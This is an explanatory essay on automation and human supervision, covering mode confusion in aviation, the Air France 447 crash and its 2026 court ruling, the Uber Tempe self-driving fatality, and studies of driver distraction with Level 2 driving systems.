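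A mode is a state in which a system follows a particular set of rules. Mode confusion means acting on a false belief about which mode the automation is in and therefore what it will do. Simple machines usually change mode only when a person switches them. More complex ones can also change when they reach a target or lose a sensor, so a person can become mistaken about the mode without having done anything. The flight control law on Air France 447 changed in this way in 2009.

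*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper, attributes mode confusion to three difficulties: identifying the current mode, understanding what it does and predicting what will happen next. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers misidentified the mode. Research has found all three difficulties among airline pilots, even those with long experience of the equipment.

*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) reported three studies of the flight management system on the Boeing 737-300. This system can follow a programmed route and descent, or hold targets for height, speed and direction that pilots set on a panel. The first study was a survey that asked 887 pilots at one airline to describe times when the system had surprised them. The 135 who replied often described trouble with the programmed descent, whose calculations they could not visualise. They also made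 28 reports of mode changes that they had not commanded. Because so few pilots replied, the survey is better evidence of what kinds of surprise occur than of how common they are.

In the second study, Sarter observed ten crews who were training to fly the aircraft. They learned the routine procedures quickly, but in their last sessions many still had trouble with unusual situations. Some could describe how the system behaved in a standard take-off but could not apply this knowledge to an aborted one.

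The third study tested 20 pilots on a simulated flight of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown this kind of automated cockpit for an average of about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training. On each routine task, fewer than six pilots had any difficulty. But when the researchers asked how they would abort a take-off at 40 knots, 16 did not mention, without prompting, that they would have to disconnect the autothrottle, which controls engine power. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the throttles forward again if the pilot pulls them back. One of the four pilots who did mention the step knew it as standard procedure but didn't know the reason for it.

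These pilots were describing what they would do, and a few argued afterwards that they could have held the throttles back by hand. Other results are harder to explain this way. Seven of the 20 did not know any way to leave the automatic approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to the landing beams, although controllers might order a sudden turn to avoid a collision. When the researchers cut off the beam that guides the descent, its indicators vanished from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the display.

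Sarter and Woods also found signs that pilots overestimated their knowledge. One participant commented, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can manage for years with a few familiar modes and rarely meet a situation that exposes what they don't know.

### Comparing the machine with the user's understanding

Experiments like this can test only a few situations. Computer scientists have looked for mode confusion more systematically by describing both the machine and the user's understanding of it as state machines. A state machine is a list of possible states, with rules for which event leads from one to another. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) applied this method to an incident from a NASA simulator study of the MD-88 airliner.

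The crew had permission to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed a function that would stop the climb there. As the aircraft got close, the autopilot began to level off, which disarmed the function. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This cancelled the levelling-off, and because the function was disarmed, the autopilot would no longer stop the climb at 5,000 feet. Passing that altitude, the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

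A simplified version of this autopilot needs three states:

- **Armed:** the aircraft is climbing and will stop at the chosen altitude.
- **Levelling:** the aircraft is close to that altitude and is levelling off.
- **Unlimited:** the aircraft is climbing and will not stop.

The autopilot moves from Armed to Levelling when the aircraft nears the altitude. Changing the climb rate in Levelling moves the autopilot to Unlimited, but changing it in Armed or Unlimited doesn't affect the state. Pressing the arming button in Unlimited returns the autopilot to Armed.

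Suppose the pilot's understanding has only two states, "will stop" and "won't stop". The pilot thinks that pressing the button ensures the aircraft will stop, and that the climb rate affects only how fast it gets there. This simplification is sensible because "will stop" is correct in both Armed and Levelling, so the pilot can predict the outcome without telling them apart, as long as nobody touches the climb rate.

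To test it, the analyst tracks both descriptions together:

| Event | Autopilot | Pilot's understanding | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Armed | Will stop | Yes |
| The aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling | Will stop | Yes |
| The pilot changes the climb rate | Unlimited | Will stop | No |

In general, the analyst pairs the machine's state *q* with the state *p* of the user's understanding. Starting from a pair (*q*, *p*) that agrees, the analyst applies every possible event to every pair that can arise. A pair that disagrees is a potential mode confusion, and the events that led to it show how it could happen. This example has six pairs, but only three can arise from the starting pair, and one of those is the error.

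Degani and Heymann, in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, account for what the user can see. An event the user observes changes the state of both descriptions, the machine's and that of the user's understanding, while an event the interface hides changes only the machine's. An event can also be "masked", meaning the user sees that something has happened but cannot distinguish it from certain other events. On the *Royal Majesty*, the console hid the loss of the satellite signal, so when the machine switched to dead reckoning, the officers still believed it was navigating by satellite.

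Rushby's program found the MD-88 error in 0.24 seconds. He then tried a repair that other researchers had proposed, and the program found a new disagreement. When he fixed that, it found another, which he also removed. Designers can use the method to check whether a repair creates new problems, which is hard to judge by intuition even for a small system.

The result depends on the analyst's guess about what users believe. Rushby based his guess on plausible expectations and did not claim that his model matched the real autopilot exactly. Such an analysis also cannot show how often a confusion will occur or whether a tired person will look at the display. It is best at finding design faults before anyone uses the system. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, applied it to the specification of a system for drivers and found 52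 transitions that broke at least one of their rules for a clear interface.

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, the crew of Asiana Airlines flight 214 expected automatic speed protection that the active mode did not provide. Their Boeing 777 was too high on its approach to San Francisco. The pilot flying selected a mode that made the aircraft start climbing towards a higher preset altitude. He then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into a hold mode in which it no longer controlled speed.

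The pilot believed the autothrottle would add power if the aircraft became too slow, as it would have in several other modes. The speed fell to about 103 knots, against a target of 137, and the crew tried to abandon the landing too late. The aircraft hit a seawall short of the runway, and three of the 307 people aboard died. The NTSB blamed the crew's handling and monitoring of the approach, but also cited the complexity of the automation and shortcomings in Boeing's documentation and the airline's training.

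The cockpit displays showed both the hold mode and the falling speed, but a pilot who read the word "hold" would also have needed to know that this mode removed the protection. By contrast, the officers on the *Royal Majesty* understood the letters but did not notice them.

### Remedies

*Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, Sarter's review of twenty years of research, lists poor feedback and inadequate understanding of the automation among the main causes of mode errors. Better displays and training address these causes directly. Designers can also remove modes, or give people a way to detect the error without knowing which mode is active.

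Removing a mode prevents confusion about it. If the ship's receiver had stopped sending positions instead of switching to dead reckoning, the autopilot would have changed to its own estimate and highlighted this on every navigation and radar display. After the accident, the autopilot's maker took steps to keep receivers with a dead-reckoning mode out of its systems. But extra modes can be useful. In Sarter and Woods's simulator study, 11 of the 14 experienced pilots programmed the computer for a descent from 29,000 feet, where they had time, and 11 used the quicker panel for a climb near the ground. The study did not test a cockpit with fewer modes, so it cannot show whether the added clarity would outweigh the lost flexibility.

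The evidence for clearer announcements is stronger. The NTSB concluded that a continuous alarm that an officer had to silence would have alerted the crew shortly after they left Bermuda. The vanishing indicators in the simulator study suggest that designers should announce a change by adding a signal rather than removing one. In Rushby's model, a light that showed whether the altitude function was armed prevented errors even by a forgetful pilot, provided the pilot checked it before every action, which people do not always do. An alarm that sounded at every brief loss of signal might also have become as familiar to the ship's officers as the chirps.

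An independent cross-check can work even when nobody knows that the mode has changed, but it has to use a separate source of information, which neither the hourly plots nor the autopilot's 200-metre comparison did. The NTSB recommended that autopilots compare several position receivers and warn the crew of any large difference. The alarm threshold would have to allow for normal disagreement, which was up to a mile between GPS and Loran-C near Bermuda. If the ship drifted steadily at half a knot, an alarm set at two miles would have sounded after roughly four hours, leaving more than a day to correct the course. This makes a cross-check the most convincing remedy for the *Royal Majesty*, though the evidence is a reconstruction of one accident rather than a trial.

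The case for training is more mixed. The ship's second officer had three weeks of on-the-job training, with no simulator practice in handling faults and no test of what he had learned. The NTSB judged this inadequate, but teaching him what "DR" meant would not have helped, because he already knew. In the simulator study, five of the six trainees forgot at least once to activate a mode after entering a new target, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Yet five of the experienced pilots did not know what the system would do if they climbed too steeply in one common mode. Experience seems to help with steps that pilots perform on every flight and much less with situations they seldom meet. Sarter and Woods therefore recommended continued training in unusual situations and mode changes, but they did not test whether it works.

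## Air France 447 and the sudden return of manual control

The pilots of Air France flight 447 had much less time to respond than the officers of the *Royal Majesty*, who had more than a day to notice a barely noticeable failure. On 1 June 2009, their Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when the autopilot disconnected and a loud alarm alerted them at once. The aircraft was close to stalling 46 seconds later. It hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the alarm, killing all 228 people aboard. France's air accident investigator, the BEA, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), using flight recorders that searchers recovered from the seabed 23 months after the crash.

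### How ice took away the airspeed

An aircraft works out its airspeed from two pressures. A pitot probe, a small tube that faces forward, measures total pressure (*P*ₜ), which includes the push of the oncoming air. Other sensors measure static pressure (*P*ₛ), the pressure of the surrounding air alone. Leaving aside a correction for the compression of air at high speed,

*v* = √[2(*P*ₜ − *P*ₛ)/*ρ*]

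where *ρ* is the density of the air. If a blockage cuts the pressure difference to a quarter, the indicated speed halves.

At high altitude, ice crystals bounce off the outside of the probe, so the crew sees no frost. But they can collect inside the tube faster than its heater can clear them, and the measured total pressure then falls towards the static pressure. In a BEA example of an A330 at 35,000 feet, the indicated speed drops from 272 knots to 97 and the indicated altitude falls by about 300 feet, although the aircraft's actual speed and altitude have not changed. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

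The A330 has three probes, and its flight control computers normally use the middle of the three speeds. This protects against one faulty probe but not against ice in all of them. The autopilot's position check on the *Royal Majesty* had a similar weakness. On flight 447, the probes iced up within seconds of each other. The autopilot disconnected, automatic thrust control soon followed, and the flight control system changed from normal to alternate law.

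A control law is a set of rules for turning the movements of a pilot's sidestick into movements of the aircraft's control surfaces. The angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air is called the angle of attack. Lift increases with this angle up to a maximum, beyond which the wing stalls and lift decreases. Normal law also limits the angle of attack, so an A330 cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. The version of alternate law that flight 447 entered lacks this protection. The aircraft still responded much as usual when the pilot raised or lowered the nose, but its response in roll was unfamiliar. It could also slow into a stall without the pilot having to pull harder and harder, as pilots must in older designs.

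### From the alarm to the sea

The captain had gone to rest eight minutes earlier and left two copilots in charge. The pilot flying, in the right seat, had 807 hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. The pilot monitoring had 4,479.

| Time | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects and the aircraft rolls to the right. | The pilot flying takes control and moves the stick left and back. |
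| 02:10:10 to 02:10:13 | The stall warning sounds twice, briefly. | The pilot monitoring asks, "What is that?" |
| 02:10:16 | The nose is rising towards 11 degrees. | The pilot monitoring says, "we've lost the speeds". |
| About 02:10:30 | The aircraft is climbing fast. | The pilot monitoring asks several times for a descent. The pilot flying lowers the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously at about 37,500 feet. | The pilot flying selects full thrust and pulls back. |
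| About 02:11:06 | All three displayed speeds agree again, at 185 knots. | The pilot flying keeps pulling back. |
| 02:11:42 | The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The warning stops within seconds. | The captain returns. |
| From about 02:12:17 | The nose comes down a little and the warning returns. | The pilot flying pushes forward, but later pulls back again. |
| 02:14:28 | The recording ends, with the nose 16 degrees above the horizon. | |

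As it climbed, the aircraft lost the speed it needed to keep flying. If thrust only balances drag, an aircraft that gains a height *h* slows from *v*₁ to √(*v*₁² − 2*gh*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. An aircraft moving through the air at 461 knots, a typical cruising speed at that height, would lose about 80 knots in a 3,000-foot climb. Flight 447 also had less thrust than level flight required, because the crew had just chosen a lower speed for turbulence and the engines had locked at the reduced setting.

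The BEA simulated the first 54 seconds after 02:10:00 and concluded that the pilot's inputs caused most of the pitch movement. Without them, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left but stayed at roughly the same height. The left display showed false airspeeds for 29 seconds, the standby instrument for 54 and the right display for at most 61. The left display was correct again before the continuous stall warning began.

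A pilot cannot judge the angle of attack from the position of the nose alone. With the wings level and the air still, the angle of attack is roughly the pitch angle minus the angle of the flight path. If an aircraft's nose is 15 degrees above the horizon while it falls along a path 25 degrees below the horizon, its angle of attack is 15 − (−25) = 40 degrees. Flight 447 fell at roughly these angles, and no instrument displayed the angle of attack to the pilots.

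### Why the warning stopped

The stall warning, a synthetic voice repeating "stall" followed by a cricket sound, is triggered when the measured angle of attack exceeds a threshold that depends on the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound. At cruising speed the threshold is only about 1.5 degrees above the normal angle of attack, so a gust or a moderate pull on the controls can set off the warning. When ice makes the measured speed falsely low, the computer applies the higher threshold for slow flight. The BEA thought this had probably cut the first two warnings short by several seconds.

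The continuous warning that began at 02:10:51 sounded for 54 seconds and then stopped, although the stall was getting worse. If all three measured speeds fall below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silence the warning. The sensors need a good flow of air, and the designers had reasoned that they might cause false alarms at such low speeds.

This rule reversed the warning's meaning for a pilot using it to judge his control inputs. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the airflow improved, the readings became valid and the warning returned. At least twice, he seems to have responded by pulling back, which silenced it again. The BEA recommended that regulators review the 60-knot rule, but the rule does not explain how the stall began. Before the rule first silenced the warning, it had sounded continuously for almost a minute, and neither pilot had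 mentioned it.

### What the crew had to perceive, diagnose and do

The pilots faced two problems in quick succession, and each required them to notice something, work out what it meant and act on it.

| | False airspeed | Stall |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | The displayed speeds are wrong. | The warning is sounding and the aircraft is shaking. |
| Diagnose | The speeds are unreliable, and a procedure exists for this. | The angle of attack is too high. |
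| Do | Turn off the remaining automation and set a known pitch and thrust. | Lower the nose and accept a loss of height. |

The pilots perceived the first problem within about 11 seconds, but neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, so the diagnosis went no further. The aircraft's central warning screen listed consequences of the fault, such as the lost autothrust and the change of control law, but no message linked them to the speed measurements. The pilot monitoring read these messages aloud in a disorganised way while the aircraft climbed. He later switched the data source for his colleague's display, which unintentionally kept the false speed there for longer.

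It is unclear whether the pilots noticed the stall warning. An altitude alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the warning became continuous, and the BEA cites laboratory research in which people under heavy workload failed to notice alarms that conflicted with what they saw. But soon after the continuous warning began, the pilot flying selected full thrust, which was part of the stall procedure, so he may have heard the warning and misjudged how to respond.

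He may also have thought the aircraft was flying too fast. He had reduced thrust just before the warning. Fifty-one seconds after it began, he said he had the impression of "speed", moved the engines to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. The warning screen had displayed a maximum speed but no minimum. Training material associated the shaking with flying too fast as well as with stalling, although an A330 shakes like this only near a stall. He may also have believed that the aircraft could not stall, which was true in normal law. This would be mode confusion, but he said too little for anyone to be sure.

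The flight director, a pair of crossbars that show a pilot how to steer, may have reinforced the error. The bars vanished when the measured speeds disagreed and reappeared automatically when two of them matched. They then guided the aircraft towards a set rate of climb instead of its cruising altitude. Around the start of the continuous warning, they indicated a slight nose-up correction, the opposite of what the stall required. The investigators could reconstruct the bars' positions but could not determine whether the pilot followed them.

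The pilot monitoring noticed the climb and asked for a descent. The BEA judged his instructions imprecise but good enough for the moment. He then went back to working on the fault, probably because the nose had come down and the problem seemed under control. At night, in cloud, he could not easily see his colleague's hand on the separate sidestick. Linked controls would have reduced this difficulty.

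### Startle and the crews who landed safely

Startle is a fast, involuntary reaction to a sudden stimulus. Surprise is the slower realisation that events do not fit expectations, and it can last until the person finds an explanation. The BEA used "startle effect" to cover some of both. It considered surprise at the autopilot's disconnection normal for any crew after hours of quiet cruising. The pilot flying had also been worried about the storms ahead and had repeatedly suggested climbing above the cloud.

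This explains his first abrupt pull fairly well, but not why he kept pulling, as the BEA acknowledged. The BEA offered several possible reasons, including attention fixed on the roll, the earlier wish to climb, and mental overload that kept him from monitoring the pitch. The evidence does not show which of these applied. A reflex lasting a second or two cannot explain inputs a minute later, but unresolved confusion might.

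Other crews had experienced the same failure. The BEA examined 13 cases in which A330s or A340s lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising, using recorded data and the crews' reports. In all 13, the autopilot disconnected and the control law changed, and in nine the stall warning sounded. In one case the speed reading was continuously invalid for 3 minutes and 20 seconds, far longer than the initial loss on flight 447. Yet every aircraft stayed within its safe limits of speed and height. Apart from five deliberate descents after stall warnings, altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet.

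The BEA found no sign that any of the 13 crews had applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure or the actions pilots are supposed to know by heart, so failing to use the procedure does not distinguish flight 447 from the flights that landed. Four of the 13 crews had not correctly identified the problem. The crews that landed mostly held a normal cruising attitude or descended, and the fault cleared before they needed to diagnose it fully.

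A separate analysis of 17 events, including two of the 13, relied on reports and statements from crews. The crews had rarely used the procedure. Some found it hard to choose a procedure with so many warnings, and others thought the procedure's title did not apply because they had no doubt that the speeds were wrong. Many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with their situation.

The comparison shows that losing airspeed readings did not make a crash inevitable, but it does not establish that the risk was low. If one such event in five ended in loss of control, 13 safe outcomes in a row would still occur about 5% of the time, and the BEA studied the cases for which it had data, not a random sample. An A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM came closer to trouble in 2003. After at least two of its probes iced up, both pilots pulled back on the stick, one of them as far as it would go, and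 the nose rose to 13 degrees. When the stall warning sounded, they pushed forward hard, and the aircraft's altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The pilots of flight 447 were thus not the only ones to overreact at first, and the TAM pilots recovered when they acted on the warning.

Because these earlier incidents ended safely, nobody established that crews were not using the procedure. Airlines, Airbus and regulators assumed that it covered the remaining risk and concentrated on replacing the probes. Air France modified its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the accident.

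### Do pilots lose the skills?

Bainbridge predicted that people who supervise automation would lose both the skill to control the process by hand and the knowledge to diagnose it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested sixteen airline pilots for both losses in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, using routine and unusual situations with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised these skills.

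The pilots had more frequent and more serious trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next and recognising failed instruments. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks. This correlation does not prove that mind-wandering caused the loss of skill, but it suggests that attentive supervision may preserve some skills that idle monitoring does not.

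Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) reached a less reassuring conclusion about manual control in *Flying the Needles*. They had 126 airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand in a simulator. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or the time since flight school, and long-haul pilots, who make few landings, tended to fly less precisely. The two studies are compatible if pilots keep the basic skill but become less precise, which is close to what Bainbridge expected.

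Neither result applies directly to flight 447, because a skill can fade only if the pilot once had it, and the two copilots had never trained in manual handling at high altitude. At that height, the same movement of the stick changes the flight path more abruptly, and the margin before a stall is small. The copilots had practised approaches to a stall years earlier, but at low altitude and expecting the warning. Their exercise in unreliable airspeed, a few months before the accident, was also at low altitude and did not include the stream of fault messages. The BEA's evidence suggests that the pilots mishandled the climb and the stall more because they had never acquired the skills than because their skills had faded.

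### Training for surprise

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested whether familiar exercises prepare pilots for unfamiliar events. They gave 18 airline pilots a stall, a wind shear close to the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the events were presented as in training, but their responses were often worse and varied widely when the same events came unexpectedly. Passing a scheduled test is therefore weak evidence of how a pilot will react to an emergency over the ocean at night.

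In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman and colleagues (2017) tested how surprise affects recovery from an upset, an unintended departure from normal flight such as a stall or an extreme bank. Twenty airline pilots practised recovering from a stall in a moving simulator, then faced one stall they expected and one they did not. When the stall surprised them, they had more difficulty following the procedure they had just practised.

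Less predictable practice can reduce this problem. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues trained two groups of ten pilots to handle control problems. One group knew what was coming, while the other met the problems in varied and unpredictable forms. The second group later coped better with a new, unexpected problem. The groups were small and the test came soon after the training, so the experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts or how much it would help in real danger. Pilots in a simulator also know that something will probably go wrong, which limits how much an instructor can surprise them.

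In 2009, simulator makers had data for normal flight and the approach to a stall but not for a fully developed stall, so crews could not practise recovering from the kind of stall that lasted more than three minutes on flight 447. The BEA recommended more realistic simulators, regular practice in manual handling and stall recovery at high altitude, and exercises that include surprise. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration adopted a rule that has required American airlines to train pilots in recovery from full stalls since March 2019. Such accidents are so rare that it will take a long time to learn from airline statistics whether the training prevents them.

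### Pilot error and company fault

The pilots' errors were decisive. The pilot flying pulled the aircraft out of a stable cruise, nobody corrected the climb sufficiently, and the crew did not recognise the stall despite a warning and strong shaking. The BEA included these errors in its causal sequence and explained them by the design of the displays and warnings, the lack of relevant training and the failure to learn from earlier incidents. Its task was to improve safety, and its report states that it does not apportion blame.

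The French courts, which had to decide on blame, have disagreed. According to key dates published by the Paris appeal court (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026), investigating judges dismissed the case in August 2019, and a higher chamber sent it to trial in May 2021. On 17 April 2023, the trial court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. It found that both companies had been negligent but that nobody had proved with certainty that their negligence caused the crash. Prosecutors appealed ten days later. After a hearing in autumn 2025, the appeal court convicted both companies on 21 May 2026 and fined each €225,000, the maximum.

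The court's own list of faults, the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues*, holds four against Airbus:

- It did not provide a message on the warning screen that explained the origin of the failure in its first seconds.
- It did not introduce a procedure for recovering from a full stall before the accident.
- It underestimated the seriousness of the failure, which it kept in the category "major" rather than "dangerous".
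- It did not properly inform airlines about the risk, and its silence and delays held up decisions on training.

Air France's two faults were that it did not train crews adequately for the situation and took too little account of their experience of icing in 2008 and 2009. The court found that each of the six faults had certainly, though indirectly, contributed to the deaths. It rejected the companies' argument that, as Airbus had put it, the pilots' faults alone had caused the accident.

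The BEA's findings support most of this list, but some of the court's claims about what would have happened otherwise are open to question. The pilots had already said aloud that they had lost their speeds, so a message saying so would have told them little new. It could still have helped if it had named the procedure and saved them from searching through the other messages. The experience of the 13 crews suggests that even pilots who recognise the fault may see no need for the procedure.

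The existing stall procedure required pilots, at the first signs of a stall, to reduce the angle of attack and apply full thrust at the same time, while losing little height. Manufacturers later revised it so that pilots lower the nose first. The court relied on experts who thought the aircraft was still recoverable at about 35,000 feet, where it was when the captain returned. The BEA thought that recovery was probably already impossible by then, and that a little lower, only an exceptionally determined crew with a good understanding of the situation could perhaps have managed it. A better procedure would have been most likely to help earlier, when the continuous warning began.

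The "major" classification is also disputed. After the accident, test pilots from EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, tried the failure in an Airbus simulator and confirmed the classification. But how test pilots handle a fault they expect is poor evidence of how surprised airline crews will behave, as the experiments on stall recovery show. The BEA concluded that the classification's assumptions about crew behaviour had not held on flight 447. The evidence for inadequate training and poor use of incident reports is firmer, because it rests on what the companies did and did not do before the crash.

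On the day of the judgment, Airbus said in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the ruling contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the prosecutors' position at the first trial and the acquittal. The company announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, which reviews questions of law and does not retry the facts. Air France also said it would appeal, according to the German broadcaster DW in *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). The convictions are not final while these appeals are pending.

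## The Tempe crash and driving systems that need constant supervision

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it struck and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The vehicle's operator was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. An alarm sounded about 0.2 seconds before the collision, whereas the crew of Air France 447 had 46 seconds between the first alarm and the edge of a stall. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB reconstructed the Tempe crash from the car's logs and video of the operator.

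### What the car detected

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own automated driving system, with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). The software sorted each object it detected into a class, such as vehicle or bicycle, and predicted the object's path from the usual goal of objects in that class and its recorded movement. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

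| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
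| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's recorded movement and started again. It therefore detected the pedestrian for several seconds without determining that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for them and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

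### Why it did not brake

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and it registered an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as one that required braking harder than 7 m/s², about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the car delayed braking for one second while the software checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber used the delay to avoid violent braking for false alarms. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

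After the one-second delay, the software could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car struck the woman at 39 mph.

Even without the one-second delay, the car could not have reached its maximum braking of 7 m/s² in the time left, because braking that builds at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach that level. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its standard system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

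### The operator and her employer

While the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Streaming records show that the phone was playing a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its log showed no such activity.

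The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". That label needs qualifying because her attention did not simply fade during the drive; she took out the phone before the car left the garage. But she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, which gave her many chances to learn that looking away usually had no consequences.

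Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one ready to take over and the other recording unusual events on a laptop. The company then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars, and provided a tablet to make the recording easier. This left no second person to watch the road or notice if the operator was watching a television programme.

A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the company's phone rules, and Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash. Finding so many violations in so few checks suggests that she was not unusual, but most of the checks followed complaints, so they can't be used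 to estimate how common phone use was.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car, live monitoring of their attention and a top speed of 25 mph. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay.

Only the operator was held criminally responsible. In March 2019, an Arizona county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with the victim's family within weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms.

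### Test vehicles and Level 2 cars

Uber designed its test car to complete a mapped route without help, and employed an operator because the system was unfinished, whereas a consumer Level 2 car needs a supervising driver by design. The operator in Tempe had three weeks of training and an employer who could check on her, both of which car owners usually lack. But most Level 2 cars try to detect an inattentive driver and remind them to pay attention, which Uber's car did not do.

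Despite these differences, in both kinds of car a person watches automation that seldom needs help. The NTSB cited inattention and overreliance on automation in two earlier crashes of Level 2 cars, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. Crash investigations cannot show how attentive drivers normally are, so researchers have also filmed people using these systems in everyday driving.

### Distraction over four weeks

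Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, lent Volvo S90s to 29 drivers around Boston for four weeks each. The cars had Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system. The researchers, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, coded video of driving on motorways and similar roads. They measured how often drivers did something else that needed their eyes and a hand, such as holding a phone, eating or using the car's touchscreen. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers analysed three groups separately:

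| Share of driving time spent on such tasks | Weeks 1–2, manual | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, manual | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

At first, Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but by the second fortnight they were more distracted with it. From the start, Group C was distracted for about a third of the time it drove with Pilot Assist. The change in Groups A and B happened over weeks, so it looks more like growing trust than the vigilance decrement, which appears within a single session.

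The size of the effect is much less certain. In the second fortnight, group B's odds of being distracted were 3.3 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 5.5). The ratios for groups A and C were 1.2 and 1.3, and neither was statistically significant. Group B's 24.7% comes from just 0.6 hours of driving with Pilot Assist, and group A's 18.8% from one hour. Group C used the system for about 26 hours, but it had newer software and a training session that emphasized the system's benefits more, so the cause of its higher distraction is unclear.

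In an earlier result, reported in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers who had got used to Pilot Assist were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. Those drivers were group A, so the result does not independently confirm the later study. Group B's drivers kept at least one hand on the wheel almost all the time.

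### What drivers learn from reminders

Most Level 2 systems are supposed to prevent this kind of distraction by reminding drivers to pay attention. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how 14 drivers responded to the reminders in a 2020 Tesla Model 3. None had used partial automation before, and each drove the car for a month. Tesla's Level 2 system, Autopilot, sensed small turning forces on the wheel to check whether the driver was holding it. If it sensed none, it displayed a message and a flashing light. If the driver did not respond, it added sounds, and eventually slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

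The drivers received 3,858 reminders over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on. Between the first week and the fourth, reminders that ended at the silent first stage rose 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles. Those that escalated fell 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles, as the drivers learned to respond before the sounds began.

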